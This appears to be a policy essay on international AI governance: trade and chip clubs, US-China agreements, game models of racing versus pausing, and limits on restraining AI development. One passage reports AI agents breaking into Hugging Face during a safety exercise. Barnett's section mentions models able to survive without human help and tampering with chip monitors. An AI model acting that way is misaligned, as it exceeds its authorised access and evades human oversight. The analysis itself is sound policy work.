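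*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites FATF figures showing that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but notes that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. FATF's lists are therefore good evidence that outside pressure can change a country's laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering.

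### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed an AI club modeled on the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. In aviation, American regulators can bar a country's airlines if its government does not supervise safety to the international standard. The AI club would likewise judge countries, in the following steps.

1. States with leading developers set up AI regulators and help other states do the same.
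2. A group of these states creates an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards. The standards might require each country to license large training projects, the companies that run them and the biggest data centres. A data centre could not then rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The organisation certifies each country that has put the standards into law and can enforce them. National regulators inspect the developers, which keeps trade secrets away from international staff. A country that cannot afford its own inspectors can ask the organisation to do the work.
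4. Members refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They might turn away a car, for example, because its maker used an uncertified model to design it.
5. Members restrict exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

In a stronger version, a country can be certified only if its own law imposes both restrictions. This discourages members from leaving punishment to one another, because a member that fails to punish loses its own access. To be lenient and keep its access, it would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

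This system treats a careful developer in a country with lax safety rules the same as that country's other developers. That is unfair, but it gives the careful developer a reason to press its government for better rules.

The import restriction is the most doubtful part of the plan. Nobody can tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped to design it, whereas a laboratory can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals. The ozone treaty's members gave up on a similar rule. Trager and colleagues recognised that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their restriction would depend on company records and early-stage verification tools. A ban on selling AI services directly would be easier to apply, because a developer with many business customers in a country needs contracts and payments there.

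To support this general approach, Trager and colleagues pointed out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year the aviation agency was founded, and 23 in 2019, even though far more people were flying. Better aircraft must account for much of that improvement. They also cited a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is more relevant, although governments may choose such enforcement for treaties they already expect to succeed.

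### A club of chip suppliers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a club that needs fewer members because it relies on a scarce input instead of large markets. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safety rules. He took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

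The most important companies in the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and some steps depend on a single company. Belfield argued that buyers could not avoid the conditions by stockpiling chips, since each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The supplying states would join because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut them. Everyone else would have to comply to keep buying chips.

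He expected the agreement to develop in stages. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip an identity number, and sellers would record every transfer in a registry. Auditors would then check the registry at random, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips might include hardware that confirms their location or disables them if the owner loses approval. Members would wait until the last stage to withhold chips from countries that had not accepted the safety rules.

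Trager and colleagues' plan has one advantage over Belfield's, which is that its import restrictions affect even a country that makes its own advanced chips, as long as that country's companies want to sell abroad. Export restrictions have little effect on such a country. Belfield's plan is easier to start, because a handful of governments already control the supply of advanced chips. He acknowledged that it would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and would annoy large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but he thought rival industries were years or decades away. He also said the case for his plan would be much weaker if developers found ways to train leading models with far less computing power.

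### How large the club has to be

The compliance condition from earlier, p × L ≥ G, shows why a club's size matters. Suppose a developer saves 20 by neglecting safety (G) and loses 30 if the club excludes it from its market (L), after allowing for whatever it could sell elsewhere. The developer will comply as long as p, the probability that neglecting safety gets it excluded, is at least 20/30, or about 0.67.

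Now suppose the club's market is worth only 15. The developer gains 5 by breaking the rules even if exclusion is certain. The required p is 20/15, or about 1.33, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Better inspection therefore cannot help a club this small, so it has to recruit more members, control something else the developer needs, or ask for less expensive safety measures.

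Suppose the market of 30 consists of five equal members, each worth 6. Four members can threaten a loss of 24, which is enough to change the developer's conduct, but three can threaten only 18. The first three to join therefore give up the developer's products without changing its conduct, so each state would rather wait until others have joined. Nordhaus had no firm answer to how a club would start. Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group could begin and expand later, which works only if the founders are large or have their own reasons to exclude unsafe products.

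Exclusion also has to be worthwhile for the members. Suppose they would lose 12 by going without the developer's models, and they value the extra safety and the warning to other developers at 8. Carrying out the threat would leave them 4 worse off, so the developer will expect them to back down. If it puts the chance of exclusion at one in four, its expected loss is 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, far below 20. The threat becomes believable if members can buy a similar model from a certified developer, so that they lose only 3 from exclusion. A ban is harder to sustain in this respect than Nordhaus's tariff, which earns money for the members that impose it.

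### Trade law, retaliation and exceptions

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating goods differently based on their country of origin. Nordhaus thought his tariff would conflict with these rules, and wanted governments to amend them openly instead of stretching an existing exception. Trager and colleagues thought an AI club could rely on exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, noted that treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members.

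The club's restrictions might still have to pass a test of necessity. WTO judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the restriction contributes to it, how far it limits trade, and whether a milder measure is available. Trager and colleagues expected the club to pass if its restrictions reduced risk and followed an agreed international standard. This seems plausible for a ban on dangerous models, but less so for a ban on cars designed with such a model, because it is harder to show that banning the cars contributes to safety. Losing a case might not matter much in practice, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 and a government that loses can delay the ruling by appealing to that body.

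Retaliation is a more serious threat, and Nordhaus's model assumes there is none. In his American example, retaliation would have to cost the United States more than $44.1 billion a year to make joining unattractive, but he did not estimate how much retaliation to expect. He proposed that the amendments permitting the tariff also forbid retaliation against it. A powerful outsider could ignore that rule, and China could withhold rare-earth metals from an AI club just as it could from the United States alone.

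Supporters also want to give outsiders less reason to retaliate. Nordhaus found that every region, even those outside it, would prefer a club with modest carbon prices and tariffs to no club, because all of them benefit from slower warming. Outsiders might instead see an AI club as a way to protect its members' developers from competition. Trager and colleagues suggested reserving seats on the governing board for states with advanced AI industries, whether or not they are allies, and helping poorer states to qualify. Belfield argued in 2024 that American controls already denied China advanced chips, so his proposed agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. China has less reason to accept that offer now that Chinese buyers can get H200 chips under licence without meeting any international safety standard.

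Members will also want to make exceptions for themselves. In the five-member example, if one member keeps buying from an excluded developer, the threatened loss falls from 30 to 24 and the developer still complies. If a second does the same, the loss falls to 18 and the developer stops complying.

National security is the most likely reason for an exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports recurring exemptions for defence or national security in the AI rules it surveyed. Governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents, so other members might not know how large an exemption was. Trager and colleagues also left military AI out of their plan. A developer might therefore lose its commercial customers in a member state but keep a valuable contract with that state's armed forces.

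Trager and colleagues address exceptions by requiring members to enforce the restrictions in order to remain certified. They admit that if a few important markets left, others might follow, and the agreement might shrink to its weaker form or collapse. The rule would be hardest to apply to the United States, which is home to Nvidia and many of the leading developers. If Washington exempted a favoured company, the other members could withdraw US certification only by giving up many of the models and chips they depend on most.

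## The case for an agreement between the United States and China first

The United States and China would be the hardest countries for a club of other states to discipline, so supporters of a US-China agreement conclude that only these two powers can hold each other to a promise. They expect other states to follow because most frontier AI development takes place in the two countries. President Trump has a similar view of the field. In November 2026 he suggested that no other country was close to the two, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

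### What two parties gain and lose

When a deal has only two parties, it is usually clear who broke it, but this is less clear for AI than for missiles because companies and their software can act without their governments' knowledge. VOA reported that nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise while running on OpenAI models. If such agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might learn which company had built them but not whether Washington had ordered the attack.

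A threat to retaliate is also easier to believe when an agreement has only two parties. Suppose that a party loses 4 units by punishing a breach, and that the punishment prevents 10 units of later harm. In a group of ten equal members, one that punishes alone loses 4 units and gains only 1, its share of the benefit. In a two-party agreement, the injured side still loses 4 but gains all 10.

Issue linkage can sustain a promise that would fail by itself. In the repeated game described earlier, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, each side has to give the next round a weight of at least 0.5 for an AI promise to hold. Suppose that both governments give it only 0.4, so the promise would fail. They also have a tariff deal with T = 4, R = 3 and P = 0, which requires a weight of only 0.25. If a breach of either deal ends both, a government that cheats might as well cheat on both. Adding the payoffs gives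 T = 9, R = 6 and P = 1, so the required weight is (9 − 6)/(9 − 1), or 0.375, which is below 0.4, and both promises hold.

But linkage exposes the AI promise to quarrels about other subjects. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in each round that an unrelated dispute ends the whole package. The weight each side gives the next round of cooperation then falls from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. This is below the 0.375 needed to sustain the package, so it fails. China broke off climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement could end the same way even if both governments had complied with it.

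An agreement between only two countries also lacks pressure from other governments. The jawboning that Chayes and Chayes described works best when many governments ask a state to explain itself. If the United States and China both found a limit on AI training inconvenient, they could drop it together, and no other government would have standing to object.

### Why patience can delay a deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and usually several deals are possible. He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both sides go without the benefits of a deal until one accepts the other's terms, and enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. States that care more about the future are easier to hold to a deal, but they have more reason to hold out for better terms,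 since they will live with those terms for a long time.

Suppose a state gets 4 per round under the terms it prefers, 3 under its rival's terms and 1 with no deal. It can get 5 in a round by cheating, so even the less favourable deal is enforceable if δ, the weight it places on the next round, is at least 0.5.

- At δ = 0.6, accepting the rival's terms now is worth 7.5 in total. Holding out for one round is worth 7 even if the rival is certain to give way, so neither side waits.
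- At δ = 0.8, accepting now is worth 15. Holding out for a round is worth 17 if the rival then gives way and 13 if it does not, so waiting pays if the chance of success is better than one half.
- At δ = 0.95, holding out pays if that chance is better than about 11 percent.

The patient states could easily enforce either deal, but they may spend years without reaching one. Fearon thought this helped explain long standoffs over trade and arms control. He also reasoned that states will not bargain hard over terms they do not expect anyone to enforce.

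The US-China talks on AI fit this second point. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September 2026 summit, and the two presidents agreed to it within a week. Neither side had much to gain by holding out. A limit on the size of training runs would be much harder to settle. A limit agreed today might preserve the American lead, while one agreed after Chinese chips improve might not, so each government would have a reason to wait for the date that suited it.

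### When self-interest favours a pause

The models so far assume that a party gains, at least at first, by breaking its promise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically useful work, and examines when a state would do better to stop even without a penalty. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

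The game has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. Five quantities determine their payoffs.

- s is the chance that a winner keeps its superintelligence under control. A player that pauses has s = 1 and one that races has s = 0.85, so a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time.
- W, between 0 and 1, is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
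- C is what a catastrophe costs each player, whoever caused it. It can be larger than 1.
- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. When it is small, even a slight lead makes victory likely.

A player's expected payoff is therefore

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s′ is the rival's safety level. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A player that races while the other pauses improves its chances by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ.

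Setting the payoff from pausing against the payoff from racing gives two conditions. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a player does at least as well to pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If the rival races, a player does at least as well to pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and q = 0.5, each state expects 0.5 if both pause. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent but accepts the risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth about 0.57 to it at C = 1, so it races, but only about 0.45 at C = 2, so it pauses. The conditions give a turning point of C = 1.59, and a state will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches 8.87.

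Below 1.59, in the range Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race. Above 8.87, in the range called Safe Harmony, both pause whatever they expect of each other. Between the two values, in the range called Trust, each state will pause if it believes the other will, and race otherwise. In this middle range, the states need assurance about each other's conduct more than they need threats.

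A clear lead produces a fourth outcome, called Subversion. Suppose that Δ = 0.2, so the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. At C = 2, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. But the laggard races, since this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The laggard will join the pause only if C is at least 3.56. If the United States is the frontrunner and China believes it can catch up, an American pause might lead China to race.

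Roussel and colleagues did not include penalties in their model, but leverage is easy to add as an expected penalty for racing. In their Subversion example, the laggard expects about 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, where a safe win is worth 1. An expected penalty of about 0.09 would be enough to make it pause. A state that already fears a catastrophe therefore needs much less outside pressure than one that does not.

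Some of the game's assumptions favour a pause. Pausing removes all the risk, and one of the players still wins safely afterwards, so nobody loses anything from the delay. The game also ends after one decision, whereas real governments could pause for a year and then reconsider. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would shrink the range in which pausing is rational. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win.

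In practice, the outcome depends on how large leaders believe C and W to be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. Later evidence from Washington is less encouraging. In September 2026 CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasted Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control. According to Frudd, Trump told journalists after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins", which amounts to a belief that W is close to 1. If he came to believe that W was 0.7, the cost at which two equal states could sustain a pause would fall from 1.59 to 0.81.

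### A coalition led by two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that C is enormous. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely.

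The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, though they expected it to admit other states with great power or with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, would have a claim to a seat, since the coalition could not track new chips without help from the companies that make them.

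The limits depend on how much computation a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The agreement would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover new models as large as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after using about four times the permitted computation. People could keep using existing models. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation, the agreement would also restrict some research. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

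A US-China deal alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They would bring in other states in three ways:

1. Persuasion comes first, since they expect governments to join once they understand the danger.
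2. Members would receive benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
3. States that still refused would face restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

These measures would put heavy pressure on a small state that imports its chips, but less on the two founders, each of which can withstand sanctions from almost everyone except the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would mean forgoing useful technology. They also wrote that governments do not yet have the political will for it. The United States and China have exchanged far more modest promises.

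### What Washington and Beijing have promised so far

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that the official Chinese summary echoed it. Neither side announced a concession in return. If one government broke the promise by letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon, the other could hardly detect it before a war. The promise also changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required human involvement in such decisions.

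Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that China also made commitments on American soybeans, energy and aircraft at the summit. These commitments may have made Washington more willing to talk, but neither government has said the dialogue was in return for them. Either government could have breached the agreement on AI only by refusing to hold talks.

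During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments named the dialogue, set a date for its next exchange, and added the incident channel. They published separate texts that are nearly identical in substance. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's eight items do not mention this agreement and refer to AI throughout.

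The two sides disagreed more about what cooperation was for. Xi said the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times, *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

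Besides the tariff cuts, the September package included a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* added that the two sides were still working on American concerns about rare earth shortages. Supporters of issue linkage would want a clause making some of these benefits depend on conduct in AI, but neither government announced one.

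Missing the November exchange would have been a clear breach, but failing to report an accident would not, because both texts promise to establish a channel without specifying which incidents a government must report through it or setting a deadline for opening it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested concentrating on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Even with a channel in place, one government might not answer the other. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

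In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the closest the two had come to the subject of the Seoul commitments. He also listed tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment talks, but did not offer them in exchange for Chinese cooperation on testing. Since he spoke only of an expectation, neither side would break a promise if they never shared these methods.

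Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The limits had not prevented the agreement, and no concession was reported in exchange, which suggests that neither president thought he was giving up much.

Exactly what they promised is unclear. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase covers a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might exclude most of a battle. In the Chinese account, from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to ensure that "AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*,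 2026). The quoted sentence does not mention military decisions. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it appeared in writing on both sides. VOA noted that the broader Shenzhen understanding did not.

A fully automated attack on a city would be a breach under any interpretation. Smaller cases are unclear because neither government has explained what makes an operation major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For example, a commander who approves a machine's recommendations without time to examine them is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that wartime pressure could lead officers to rely on machines in this way unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make. Both armed forces are adopting more AI. Frudd reported that, seven weeks before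 the Shenzhen meeting, the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He gave no text or timetable. The presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The states left out

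A bargain that suits two governments can harm other countries. The two might restrict only the uses of AI that threaten each other, such as attacks on military networks, and not those that threaten smaller countries. The MIRI draft raises a different worry, because it would forbid every other state to build models beyond a certain size while American and Chinese companies retained the large models they had already trained and kept selling access to them. The government of Brazil or Kenya could reasonably ask why it should accept always having to buy access from these companies.

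Such governments can also turn to China. Asia Times (2026) reported before the Washington summit that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If China values its standing with these countries, it will be reluctant to join the United States in sanctioning them.

Supporters reply that most states already have little say over frontier AI. Few could build a frontier model, a catastrophe would harm them all, and the broad forums that give them a vote have not restrained either leading power. An agreement that made American and Chinese developers more careful would protect other states even if it gave them no say. This is a good argument for limits that the two governments place on themselves, but a weaker one for limits they impose on other states.

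Nuclear diplomacy offers some evidence on whether other countries would join an agreement that the United States and China made first. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and in the final text they won a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Almost every country eventually joined. India, which called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out along with Pakistan and Israel, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

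The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water had a similar result. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves, and more than a hundred states signed. France, which already had nuclear weapons, and China, which was about to test one, both refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban was still useful without them, because each test added only some fallout. A single holdout could defeat a ban on superintelligence, since by MIRI's account one developer outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

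## The case that international leverage cannot hold AI development back

A holdout can defeat a ban on superintelligence only if it can do without the chips, customers and goodwill of the states behind the ban. Sceptics of leverage think a holdout can already manage without them or will soon be able to. Some of these sceptics oppose binding limits because they expect rivals to ignore the limits and take the lead. Others would welcome limits but doubt that governments can keep them in force for long.

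### Limits that only one side keeps

Shortly before the Paris summit, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued against binding limits in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They see the American lead in AI as a key part of national security and think the United States would be foolish to risk it for a treaty that others will not honour.

McBride and Thierer doubt that states could agree on what a treaty should enforce. They cite research in which people within a single country disagreed about how a well-behaved model should act, and they expect countries with different political systems to disagree more. They think monitoring would be even harder. Nuclear treaties had a clear aim, and the weapons often needed parts that were scarce, expensive or hard to move. An AI inspector would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which they think rivals are very unlikely to grant. Developers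 had refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes. McBride and Thierer also expect governments to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and say that global agreements will never bind illiberal states. They argue that if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would use the time to catch up. They still think dialogue on AI safety is wise.

The Trump administration holds a similar view. It rejected centralised international control at the UN, and its AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Washington repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that everything depends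 on winning.

McBride and Thierer's argument is strong against limits that the United States would accept alone, especially if the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, as MIRI estimated. It is weaker against a reciprocal limit, because a rival that also stops does not catch up. The argument then depends on the claim that a rival could cheat undetected. Arms control gives some reason to doubt this. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and Moscow eventually gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar. However, training runs are harder to count than missiles, and inspecting them could expose a company's trade secrets.

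### A promise not to use future strength

Even if inspection worked perfectly and both governments preferred a deal to a race, the deal could still fail because of what political scientists call the commitment problem. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that because fighting is costly and risky, there will usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. According to the paper, states sometimes fight anyway because they hide their strength or resolve in order to get better terms, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the settlement.

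Fearon illustrated the second answer with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Repeated meetings do not help, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. The threat of retaliation that sustains promises in a repeated game likewise fails if a breach leaves the injured side too weak to carry it out.

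*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out when a shift in power makes a deal impossible. Suppose states A and B can share benefits from AI worth 100 a year for two years. Either can instead start an all-out struggle, which destroys a tenth of the benefits and gives the winner all the rest. A has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but, because B is growing stronger, will have only a 10 percent chance next year.

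- If they struggle now, 180 is left to win. A expects 70 percent of it, or 126, and B expects 54.
- If they agree to give A 65 and B 35 each year, A gets 130 and B gets 70. Both prefer this to a struggle.
- Next year, however, B could expect 90 percent of 90, or 81, from a struggle. It will therefore refuse to settle for 35, and A can count on no more than 19.
- Even if B offers A the whole 100 this year, A ends up with 119. This is less than 126, so A starts the struggle now.

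B would promise to accept 35 next year, and both would be better off if A could believe it. Under Powell's general condition, a deal fails when the rise in what the growing state can get by force exceeds what both sides save by avoiding the struggle. Here the rise is 27 (81 − 54), which exceeds the saving of 20 (200 − 180).

In this two-year example, the deal survives if A's chance next year is at least about 18 percent. A longer future makes the problem worse, because one generous year cannot make up for many bad ones. If the two states share benefits indefinitely and care almost as much about later years as about this one, Powell's formula implies that a fall of just over 11 percentage points would prevent a deal. Patience makes it easier to deter cheating between equals, but also makes a state that expects to decline more afraid of waiting.

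In AI, either power could be in A's position. The United States might fear that a pause would let China close the gap, while China might fear an American superintelligence. The struggle need not be a war, since Powell applied the same reasoning to coups and other wasteful ways of locking in an advantage. A government worried about decline might tighten an embargo or speed up its own AI development. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that still seems harmless, but they think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

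The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In one of Fearon's later models, which Powell discusses, two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding and they never fight. But they may fight over a piece of land, such as a mountain pass, that suddenly makes its owner much stronger. AI agreements would therefore be easier to sustain if capabilities and the power they bring grow smoothly than if a breakthrough gives one state a sudden advantage.

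The commitment problem also affects what an agreement should ask for. A promise not to misuse superintelligence is hard to believe, since its owner may later be too strong to punish. Others can still respond if someone starts to build it, so a promise not to build it is more credible. But such a halt works only if nobody can build superintelligence in secret and the balance of power does not shift for other reasons.

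### How governments could lose control of AI development

Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to. He works at MIRI and bases his analysis on its draft treaty. He is mainly concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, or that could become such a model or help someone build one.

He argues that governments have to act before developers train these models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few, so governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because no one yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training routinely creates many copies on different machines, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary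 hard drive.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that become more capable when they run for longer; the training of a dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive without human help |
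| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; the spread of chip production; training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; social dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a US-China war |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; governments' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments could remove most of the political obstacles by changing their minds, but several of the technical obstacles are permanent. A government that waits until voters demand action may no longer be able to act.

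Better algorithms are the most serious threat to any rule based on computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the computation an agreement allows. Developers could train it within the limit after a little more than four years at the slower rate, or a little more than one year at the faster rate. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would cover ordinary computers. The estimates come from a period of open and well-funded research, so restrictions on research would probably slow the decline. Barnett thinks such restrictions are feasible while few people can advance the frontier, but much less feasible once AI can do the research.

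The supply of chips is still concentrated, and most computing power for AI is in fairly few large data centres, but smuggling and legal sales are increasing the number of chips elsewhere. Tracking 95 percent of the world's chips would not help if the rest were enough for one large secret training run. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it begins. Developers are improving methods for training one model across distant sites, which could let a group of small data centres do the work of a large one.

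Barnett nevertheless thinks governments still have time. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he wants them to track chips, fund monitoring technology, require developers to report on their models' capabilities, and keep chip production concentrated. Keeping production concentrated depends partly on export controls, which may also encourage China to replace foreign suppliers.

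Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that restrictions can last. They expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Many groups may want to try, since a 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects in 37 countries on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest steering research towards technology that helps defenders, and sharing methods that keep AI under control. The United States shared safety methods with a rival during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so cooperation on safety methods could survive without threats. But this cooperation would not stop a government or company from skipping the methods to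 save time.

These doubts apply most strongly to a long ban like MIRI's. Barnett notes that close monitoring of training matters less for rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments, for example, do not depend on keeping chips scarce. A temporary limit may also be worth having if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

### The reply to the case for racing

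Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to those who would rather race to AGI than accept limits. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They focus on the assumptions about dominance and rivals, and argue that even the winner could face a catastrophe.

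They set out the argument as a series of changes to a two-player game. The numbers show what one player gets in each case.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this player races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
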